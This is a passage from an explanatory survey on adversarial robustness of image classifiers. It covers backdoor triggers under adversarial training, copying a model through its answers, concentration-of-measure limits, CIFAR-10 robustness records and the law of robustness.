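|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 68.0% |

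They found the same effect with a certified training method based on interval analysis. They argue that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fragile patterns and rely on sturdier ones, and that a sticker that always appears with the same label is a very sturdy pattern. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer thought this described the findings better than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

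Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect but found that it depends on the type and size of the changes used in training. With ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10, backdoor attacks that used small patches became more successful as the perturbation budget rose to 12/255. At 16/255, their success rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy dropped to about 70%. Training against small shifts in pixel positions cut the success rate of a checkerboard trigger from 100% to 3.0%, probably because the shifts distort the patch. Clean accuracy in that case was 84.2%.

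Training with position shifts did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but ℓ∞ training with a budget of only 4/255 cut that attack's success from 98.5% to 4.6%. Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of training and reduced the average success of seven backdoor attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. Adversarial training can therefore help or harm, depending on whether its changes disrupt the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know in advance.

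### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it inputs and training a new network on the answers. Any architecture that gives useful answers supplies these training examples, and the copy can have a different architecture. Even a rough copy may be enough to prepare other attacks, just as the stand-in detector was enough in the PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues.

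The number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model depends on what each reply contains. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 3,072 input values plus a constant. If it returns the exact score, 3,073 queries are enough to find all the weights and the constant. An input of all zeros gives the constant, and changing one value to 1 raises the score by that value's weight. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", each reply carries at most one bit, so learning 3,073 numbers to 32 bits each would take at least 98,336 queries.

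A deep network has more weights and is harder to copy exactly. The owner of a network with any architecture can also limit the number of queries and the detail of the replies. These limits slow copying but don't rule it out, and they don't help once the attacker has the weights.

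## How much robustness do the data allow, and how close are the best models?

Some theorems limit the robustness of every classifier, whatever its architecture. But they assume that images are spread far more evenly over the space of possible pixel values than photographs are, and measurements on real images indicate that much more robustness is possible. On CIFAR-10, the best networks classify about 74% or 75% of images correctly under the standard ℓ∞ test, while one estimate of the highest achievable accuracy is about 90%. Accuracy falls short of 100% partly because some attacks change what a picture shows, so that people misclassify it too.

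### Why half a sphere is close to all of it

The theorems rest on a geometric fact called concentration of measure. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the strip from the equator to 0.1 south of it, measured along the surface, covers 5% of the surface. Adding this strip to the northern hemisphere leaves 45% of the surface outside.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and on a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, points more than 0.1 below the equator are extremely rare. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A point's height above or below the equator is one of these coordinates, so a point 0.1 below the equator is about 5.5 times as far from it as is typical.

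Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a known bound on the share of the sphere that remains outside. If the hemisphere grows by ε in n dimensions, this share is at most

√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −15.4 and the share is at most about 1.3 in 10 million. Smaller distances give a less extreme result:

| Distance added to the hemisphere | Left outside on a globe | Left outside in 3,072 dimensions, at most |
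|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.3 in 10 million |

The same limits hold for a region of any other shape that covers half the sphere. According to a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, widening a hemisphere by a given distance adds less area than widening any other region of the same size by that distance.

### From geometry to a limit on classifiers

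Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of this sphere "cat". The rest then covers at least half, so widening it by 0.1 takes in all but 1.3 in 10 million of the sphere's points. An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.1 can push any "cat" point in the widened region across the boundary. If real cats are spread evenly over the sphere, the classifier therefore already mislabels, or can be made to mislabel, all but 1.3 in 10 million of them. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

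Real classes do not spread evenly, so Shafahi and colleagues include a number V, the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. Their theorem puts the probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or vulnerable at no less than

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

In the example, this falls to zero when V reaches about 7.4 million. In 3,072 dimensions, images can reach that value without extreme crowding. A polar cap that stops about 5 degrees short of the equator covers only about 1 ten-millionth of the sphere, so cat images spread evenly over it would have a V too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

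Shafahi and colleagues proved similar results for a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, since images do not lie on a sphere. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, at least 93% of its images would be misclassified or vulnerable to an attack within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who could change any 200 of an image's 3,072 values would succeed on all but about 4 images in a million.

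The cube theorem, however, guarantees very little for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether one pixel value is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can change the answer only if that value lies within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread images. Shafahi and colleagues point out that examples of this kind nearly match their bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

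Letting a classifier answer "don't know" partly avoids the limit on robustness, because the labelled regions no longer have to cover every possible image. But an attacker could still make the classifier useless by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

### When a few errors are enough

Another group of theorems starts from the errors a classifier already makes. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task they could analyse completely. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. In principle the task is easy, because a rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always right and withstands any change smaller than 0.15.

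Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

They then proved a limit for every possible model. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

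Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, as in randomised smoothing. The limits work out as follows:

| Errors on the inner sphere | Limit in 500 dimensions | Limit in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the limit on how far a typical input can be from the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and the distances they measured were always close to the limit for the network's error rate.

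This limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and architecture affected whether a network reached that point. One of the three designs squares the input to each hidden unit, so its boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid. This suits the task because a sphere is a special case of an ellipsoid. When both were trained the same way on an unlimited supply of fresh points, this network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples, while the ReLU network still had some.

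When the researchers limited the training set to one million points, the ellipsoid network again made no errors on 20 million test points. But its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, so adversarial examples existed. The right architecture worked only with enough data, and the researchers could choose it only because they knew the exact shape of the classes, which nobody knows for photographs of cats and dogs.

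*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, also from 2018, argues that its method would produce a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest number of training points.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every space that concentrates as the sphere does. The proof widens the region of errors twice. For example, suppose errors cover 1% of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, in the shape that is hardest for an attacker to reach. Widening that region by 0.042 makes it cover half the sphere, and widening it by another 0.042 makes it cover 99%. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has an error within 0.084 of at least 99% of points.

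Their theorem also covers data made up of n independent values, whatever their distributions. An attacker has to change only on the order of √n of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this result does not apply directly to images.

Training sets fit the assumption of independence much better, because researchers usually assume that training examples are drawn independently. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat a whole training set of m examples as a single point with m coordinates. Suppose that training on random data has a small but non-negligible probability of producing some failure, such as misclassifying a chosen image. An attacker who sees the whole training set can make that failure almost certain by replacing on the order of √m examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √m is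 about 224.

This poisoning theorem applies to every architecture. It is consistent with the certificates that Levine and Feizi obtained by combining the votes of many networks, because those certificates cover limited numbers of changes to particular training sets. The theorem does not apply to failures that practically never happen by chance.

### If a smooth generator made the images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a more realistic assumption. They supposed that images come from a generator, a function that turns d random numbers from a normal distribution into a picture. The generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. If L is its Lipschitz constant and no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images that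 a change of size η or less can push into another class is at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this share is 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. If L is 1 and the images are scaled to the same typical length as the random inputs, about √d, then 2L is about 20% of an image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images and neither puts more than 45% of images in any one class, then for at least 73% of images a single change of size 2L or less alters both answers. This gives a theoretical reason why adversarial examples transfer between architectures, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed in 2013.

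The networks of the time were far less robust than the limit allows. Using a generator with d = 100 for CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that changes of up to 10% of an image's length can fool any classifier on a quarter of images. Changes of only 0.02% fooled an undefended Wide ResNet on its most vulnerable quarter of images, and changes of 0.2% fooled one with adversarial training. Even the more robust network was therefore fooled by changes about 50 times smaller than the calculated limit. The theorem does not explain most of that fragility, although the true limit may be lower than the calculated one.

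### What measurements on real images show

Nobody knows the density of real photographs in pixel space, so nobody can calculate V for cats. But researchers can test whether the number of dimensions alone makes images vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies. They proved that an attacker needs exactly twice the ℓ2 change to fool every classifier of the larger digits. Since the larger images also have twice the ℓ2 length, the best achievable robustness relative to image length is the same at both sizes.

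Higher resolution therefore doesn't by itself lower the limit on robustness. But it did make networks without adversarial training more fragile, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. This may also help explain why Tang and colleagues found that networks found by architecture search were less robust when they had larger inputs.

The variety of the images seems to matter more than their size. The enlarged digits have 3,136 pixels, close to the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet even after adversarial training, networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs spread over a more complex region than digits do, which would lower their V and therefore the ceiling on any classifier's robustness. The experiment is consistent with this, but it compares trained networks and does not measure the ceiling.

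Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to estimate the ceiling from the images. They looked for an imaginary classifier whose mistakes would help an attacker as little as possible. For ℓ∞ changes, their method works like this:

1. Find the images that have many others close by, and group them into clusters.
2. Enclose each cluster in a box, and treat everything outside the boxes as the region where the classifier makes errors.
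3. Adjust the share of images used for the clusters until the error region contains about as many images as a real classifier gets wrong.
4. Widen the error region by the attacker's budget and count the test images that now fall inside it.

For ℓ2 changes, they built the error region from balls instead. The results for three settings, compared with the most robust networks then available, were:

| Data and budget | Network: clean error | Network: error under attack | Imaginary classifier: clean error | Imaginary classifier: error under attack |
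|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Handwritten digits, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

On digits under ℓ∞ attacks, the network of Mądry and colleagues was already close to the estimate. On CIFAR-10, its error rate under attack was 24 percentage points higher than concentration could account for. A smaller error region, which held 5.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, held only 18.1% after it was widened.

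Concentration may allow more robustness than the table suggests, because the search may have missed a better error region. The method converges on the right answer only as the number of images grows without limit, and CIFAR-10 has relatively few images for a space of 3,072 dimensions. The search also finds an error region rather than a classifier, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a network with those errors might be infeasible. They conclude that concentration is not the only reason networks are vulnerable.

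### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues argued that this is sometimes unavoidable and proved that on certain tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

The task Tramèr and Boneh used to show that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict also illustrates this point. The strong value matches the label 95% of the time, and the sum of the weak values matches it 99.9% of the time. The two disagree on about 5% of examples, nearly always because the strong value is wrong. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak values in about 80% of these disagreements.

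After an ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak values, the two signals disagree on about 95% of examples, and the strong value is right on those examples. The classifier can't distinguish these from unattacked examples where the signals disagree, so it still follows the weak values about 80% of the time and is right on only about 19% of attacked examples. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

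The conflict arises because the strong value, the only signal that survives the attack, is sometimes wrong. If it always matched the label, a classifier could be both perfect and robust. The definition of an adversarial example also matters, because in this task an attacked example of one class looks just like an ordinary example of the other, and it is debatable whether the original label is still correct. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the definition Tsipras and colleagues used agrees with their own only if small changes never alter the true answer.

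Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that the classes in real image collections are well separated. If pictures of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size ε, so the data do not require a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

But separation only shows that such a classifier exists. Gilmer's two spheres are 0.3 apart, and the ReLU network trained on them still misclassified points close to typical ones. New pictures may also be closer together than those in the collection that was measured.

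Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) concluded in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be. This kind of concentration helps the defender. It is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, in which data spread so widely that nearly every point lies close to every large region.

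An image is safe from changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier gives its label. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves less than 1 part in 10¹⁴⁰ of its volume, and removing a layer 0.1 thick from any other shape of the same volume leaves no more than that. Almost all the safe images must fit into the remaining volume.

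Crowding alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might crowd into the same place. Pal and colleagues proved that one exists if each class has its own small region and few of its members come within 2ε of another class's region. In one of their examples, the points of one class lie within 0.1 of the pole of a sphere, with their distances from the pole spread evenly, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly. The density of the first class grows without bound near the pole, so V is infinite and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues puts no limit on robustness.

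A robust classifier for this example is easy to find. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, about 1.6 from the pole. A boundary drawn 0.8 from the pole would therefore leave almost every point of both classes more than 0.6 from an error.

Pal and colleagues infer that photographs crowd together in this way, but they do not measure it. The proof does not show how to find the robust classifier in general, though they did build a classifier for data that lie near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. On handwritten digits, it certified robustness to some changes that were too large for randomised smoothing to certify.

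### The best CIFAR-10 score and its predicted ceiling

Adversarial training improved greatly between 2017 and 2024. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues presented in 2017 classifies 44% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% under the same attack, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

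They got there mainly by using more computation and dividing it better between the size of the network and the amount of data. First they trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from several image generators. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. For perfect synthetic images, it has the form

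loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the fit determines the other constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. In the formula, less realistic synthetic images increase both E and the effect of having too few images.

With good synthetic images, the law favours increasing N and D at about the same rate. It also indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested these predictions:

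| Network | Weights | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Previous leading WideResNet | 267 million | 70.69% |
| The same approach with a modified architecture | – | 71.07% |
| Smaller WideResNet, same training computation as the first | 79 million | 71.59% |
| Largest WideResNet, trained on 500 million samples | – | 73.71% |

The modified architecture, the work of another team, raised accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 3 points for the larger training run.

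The 73.71% result is still close to the best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists this network first in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from the same ranking at 8/255, none published after 2024. However, MeanSparse, a 2024 method, reportedly reached about 75%, so the record depends on whether one accepts that figure.

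The new network is also much closer to the limit that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated from the images in 2019. It gets 6.3% of clean images and 26.3% of attacked images wrong, compared with 5.9% and 18.1% for their imaginary classifier. The gap under attack on CIFAR-10 has shrunk from about 24 points to about 8, although the true limit may allow more robustness than they estimated.

According to the scaling law, larger training runs will not close the rest of the gap. Accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

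An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain. Three ways of fitting the data gave similar but not identical results, and the accuracy figure also depends on converting predicted loss into accuracy. More importantly for the choice of architecture, every network in the fit was a WideResNet trained in much the same way, so the plateau describes networks of that kind and has not been proved for all networks. Bartoldson and colleagues call for better architectures and more efficient training methods.

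### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Because of the predicted plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the attacked images still matched their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions.

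Assuming people would have classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, would have scored 85.31%.

The researchers considered an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants (three people and GPT-4) labeled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

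Removing the invalid images changes the scores considerably:

| | All attacked images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

This correction favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it had misclassified, so any among its correct answers stayed in the test. The estimate for people is also generous, since it assumes they would make no mistakes on images they never saw. There were only three participants, all from the research team, so the close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck.

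The study nevertheless shows that a score of 100% at 8/255 is the wrong target. Some CIFAR-10 images lie so close to another class that an attacker can change the right answer within the budget, just as a short line turns the handwritten 4 into a 9. Without the invalid images, people still lead the network by 17 points, so those images explain only part of its shortfall.

### Whether human vision proves that robustness is possible

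People recognise photographs despite changes that reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Pal and colleagues treat this as evidence that robust classifiers for natural images exist, and therefore that such images must be concentrated in small regions. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude that if small changes don't fool people, then a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can't be an accurate model of natural images.

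However, researchers have never tested people as severely as they have tested networks. Nobody can compute a brain's gradients to find the change to an image that would most mislead a particular person. The images in the human studies came from attacks on networks, so the studies tested only whether those attacks transfer to people. Tramèr and colleagues regard transfer as a weak test of a defended network, and it is probably a weak test of a person too.

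Even these indirect attacks sometimes work, according to earlier experiments that Bartoldson and colleagues describe. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used ordinary networks to make adversarial images that misled people, but only when they had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs could also mislead people, and more easily if the attacked network was robust. Extra viewing time may not help people with such images. Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that individual neurons in the primate visual system are also vulnerable.

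Attacks on robust networks affect human perception more than attacks on other networks do, which suggests that robust networks rely on some of the same patterns as people. If so, as networks improve, more of the attacks that still succeed will change what people see, and tests will need to check whether the original labels still apply.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the correct label for a photograph is usually whatever people say it shows. People can be wrong by this standard only when they disagree with each other or have too little time.

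Human vision is good evidence that a classifier could be more robust than today's networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, but it isn't evidence that any classifier could withstand every small change. It also doesn't give designers an architecture to copy. A large enough network could in principle approximate how a person classifies images, but the universal approximation theorem doesn't give the required size.

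## How large must a robust network be, and of what form?

No theorem yet gives a useful minimum size for a robust image classifier. The best-known result, the law of robustness, indicates that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more weights than just fitting them. But its proven constants are too loose to rule out a network of any practical size on CIFAR-10. The form of the network also matters, because some kinds stay fragile however large they are.

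### The law of robustness

Solving n equations generally takes n unknowns, and a model with about n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit takes many more. Their law concerns a function f with p parameters that gives one number for each input. Suppose each of the n training inputs xᵢ has d values and a label yᵢ between −1 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law is:

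if the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is at most σ² − ε, then L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the most it can magnify a change in its input. The noise level σ² is the variance in the labels that the inputs cannot explain, and ε is how far the training error falls below σ². With high probability over the training data, the law holds for every function in the class at once, so it covers any function in the class that a training method might find.

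In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, even a model that captured the true pattern perfectly would have an average squared error of about 0.13, because the flips are unpredictable. A model with a lower training error must have fitted some of the wrong labels. Fitting the training data exactly or almost exactly, including the wrong labels, is called interpolation.

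The law assumes noisy labels, because a smooth function with few parameters might fit clean labels perfectly. It also assumes that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property because of concentration of measure. The law also holds for a mixture of several groups that each have the property, but nobody knows how well photographs fit this description.

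### Why a small model has to be steep

The proof bounds the probability that a model can match random labels. Suppose coin flips set each label to +1 or −1, and a function f is chosen before anyone sees the data. If L is small, isoperimetry makes the values of f concentrate near their average. That average can't be close to both +1 and −1, so for at least one of these values, the probability that f takes it is at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n examples have that label, so the probability that f fits all the examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

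A model can compute many functions, and one of them might fit by luck. If rounding each parameter to one of k levels barely changes the function, the model has in effect kᵖ functions to choose from. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most

kᵖ × exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p × log k is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives a minimum of about √(nd/p), ignoring the logarithm. A model can therefore fit random labels by having more parameters or by being steeper, and the law quantifies the tradeoff.

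### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Without the constants and the factor ε/σ, the bound works out as follows:

| Parameters | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about nd parameters are enough. Their function stores every training input and its label, and surrounds each input with a smooth bump that falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so no bump affects the function's value at another training input. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 153.7 million for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

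The law requires 154 million weights for a CIFAR-10 network when L = 1, but a network can be robust with a much larger L. The law applies to inputs scaled to a typical length of 1, and on that scale L = 1 is extremely smooth. Before scaling, an image whose values are all 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is only 1.8% of its length. If a function outputs +1 for this image and L is below 55, its output stays positive under every change within that budget. According to the table, the law allows this with only 50,000 parameters.

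The right value of d is also uncertain. Photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective" dimension. They compared it with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence. The experiments also measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images, while the law concerns ℓ2 smoothness and training error.

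By the same reasoning, they suggested that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they called this highly speculative. They took the effective dimension to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite a published estimate of only about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters. The largest LipNeXt has more parameters than that, yet its certified accuracy on ImageNet is only 41% even at a small radius. Either the larger prediction is closer to the truth, or something other than size limits the network's accuracy.

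The constants are also a problem. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), a preprint, proves a version in which every constant is explicit, though not optimised. This version divides the bound by 512 and keeps the logarithmic factor. For Gaussian inputs that match CIFAR-10's in number and dimension, with completely random labels, it guarantees an L above 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The figure of 154 million therefore reflects how the required number of parameters grows with the data, but it is not a proven minimum.

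### What counts as size

The law applies to almost any architecture, but the form of a network affects how many parameters count. Each shared weight in a convolutional network counts only once. If most weights are zero, only the others count, apart from a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that distillation, which means training a huge network and then teaching a small one to imitate it, can improve the small network's bound only by a factor logarithmic in the size of the large one.

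For a network with D layers, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which decreases with depth for fixed n, d and p. This benefit of depth almost disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate, as it does in networks built for certification, so designers of such networks have little reason under the law to prefer depth to width.

The law fails for three-layer networks if the parameters can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke built a counterexample with one adjustable parameter, a. They divided the sphere into 2ᵈ regions according to the signs of the coordinates and numbered every way of labelling the regions +1 or −1. Setting a to 7, for example, makes the network compute a smoothed version of the seventh labelling.

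With 30 dimensions and 10 million random training points, some value of the parameter a almost certainly fits at least three-quarters of the labels. Under the law, L would have to be around 17,000 when p = 1, but for this network it is of the order of 30^1.5, or about 160. This is possible because a can have about a billion binary digits, enough to store a label for every region. No practical network has weights with that many digits. The construction also uses an activation function that nobody knows how to write down, and it is not known whether ReLU networks could do the same.

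Two-layer ReLU networks do not have this escape, according to a preprint by Shmalo (July 2026), *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured in 2021 that a two-layer network with m hidden units that fits n noisy labels has an L of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights. Shmalo proves this, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous activation function made of straight pieces. The proof assumes that the inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution or uniformly from a sphere.

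The proof relies on the shape of these functions. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat crease, and creases in different places cannot cancel each other. If the function's slope never exceeds L, it can change by at most 2L across a crease, so enormous weights are possible only if they cancel on the same crease. For example, 1,000,000 × ReLU(x) − 999,999 × ReLU(x) is just ReLU(x). Shmalo rewrites each network with one unit per crease, which limits the strength of every unit, and then counts functions instead of weights.

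Under this law, a smooth fit needs roughly one hidden unit per training example. Shmalo also constructs a smooth ReLU fit with 2n units for points that are far enough apart. For 50,000 examples of 3,072 values each, this network would have 100,000 units and about 307 million incoming weights, twice nd. The proof does not extend to smooth activation functions such as GELU, because they have no creases.

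### Dropping the assumptions about the data

Wu and colleagues removed the isoperimetry assumption, so their law covers any inputs within a bounded region, but it gives a weaker bound, with L at least of order √(n/p). In the CIFAR-10 example, 50,000 parameters would then bring the bound down to 1. The extra factor of 3,072 in the original law comes entirely from the assumption about how the inputs are spread.

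They also proved a bound that holds for any function, however many parameters it has. If many points (n) lie in a region with few dimensions (d), some must be close together. When noise gives these neighbours different labels, any function that fits both has to be steep, with L at least of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is 224 in 2 dimensions, 2.9 in 10 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072. More data can therefore make a smooth fit impossible, but only if the data have few effective dimensions.

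Peter relaxes other assumptions to allow models with several outputs, training examples that depend on earlier ones, and groups of inputs that concentrate to different degrees. Another extension covers inputs that concentrate less strongly than isoperimetry requires. It keeps the original rate only if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor of at least 3.9, is no more than about 61 times the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10 that allows at most about 790,000 parameters, so this extension does not cover networks large enough for the original law to allow a very smooth fit.

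All these laws use the Lipschitz constant, which measures the steepest slope anywhere, even where no image lies. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that instead uses the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. For classifiers that fit n examples, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers available. With the CIFAR-10 figures, the bound reaches 1 when p is about 2.8 million, far below 154 million. The size a network needs therefore depends heavily on how robustness is measured.

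### Why more parameters are not enough

The law sets a lower limit on L, so a large network can still be very steep, depending on its form. Bombari and colleagues studied this in 2023, as Peter recounts. One of their models stayed non-robust at every size. Its first layer kept its random weights, and training changed only the output weights. Another model, a simplified version of a wide network with a symmetric activation function, reached the robustness that the law allows once p was about nd.

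A smooth fit to the training data may also be useless on new data. The function that Bubeck and Sellke built from bumps outputs zero for nearly every new point on the sphere, because those points are also more than 1 away from every training point.

More, Das and colleagues (2026) try to connect the law to robustness on new data in *Does Order Matter*, a preprint with no experiments. Suppose a function with L = 1 fits every training label, 3.3% of which are wrong, and an attacker can move each input by 0.1. The squared error on attacked training examples is then at most 0.01. On new examples, the average squared error is at least 0.13 even without an attack, because no model can predict which labels are wrong. A function can therefore look much more robust on its training set than on new data.

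Part of that gap comes from errors in the test labels, which don't matter to someone who wants the true answers. More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues found. Their argument doesn't involve the number of parameters, so it doesn't establish how large a network must be to stay robust on new images.

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (2022), Li, Jin and colleagues proved that, for some data with well-separated classes, a ReLU network of moderate size can be robust on its training examples, but robustness on new examples requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d. That is much faster than growth in proportion to nd. Even a size that rose by only 1% with each added dimension would reach about 19 trillion at 3,072 dimensions. But this worst-case theorem proves only that such data exist,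 and photographs may be much easier.

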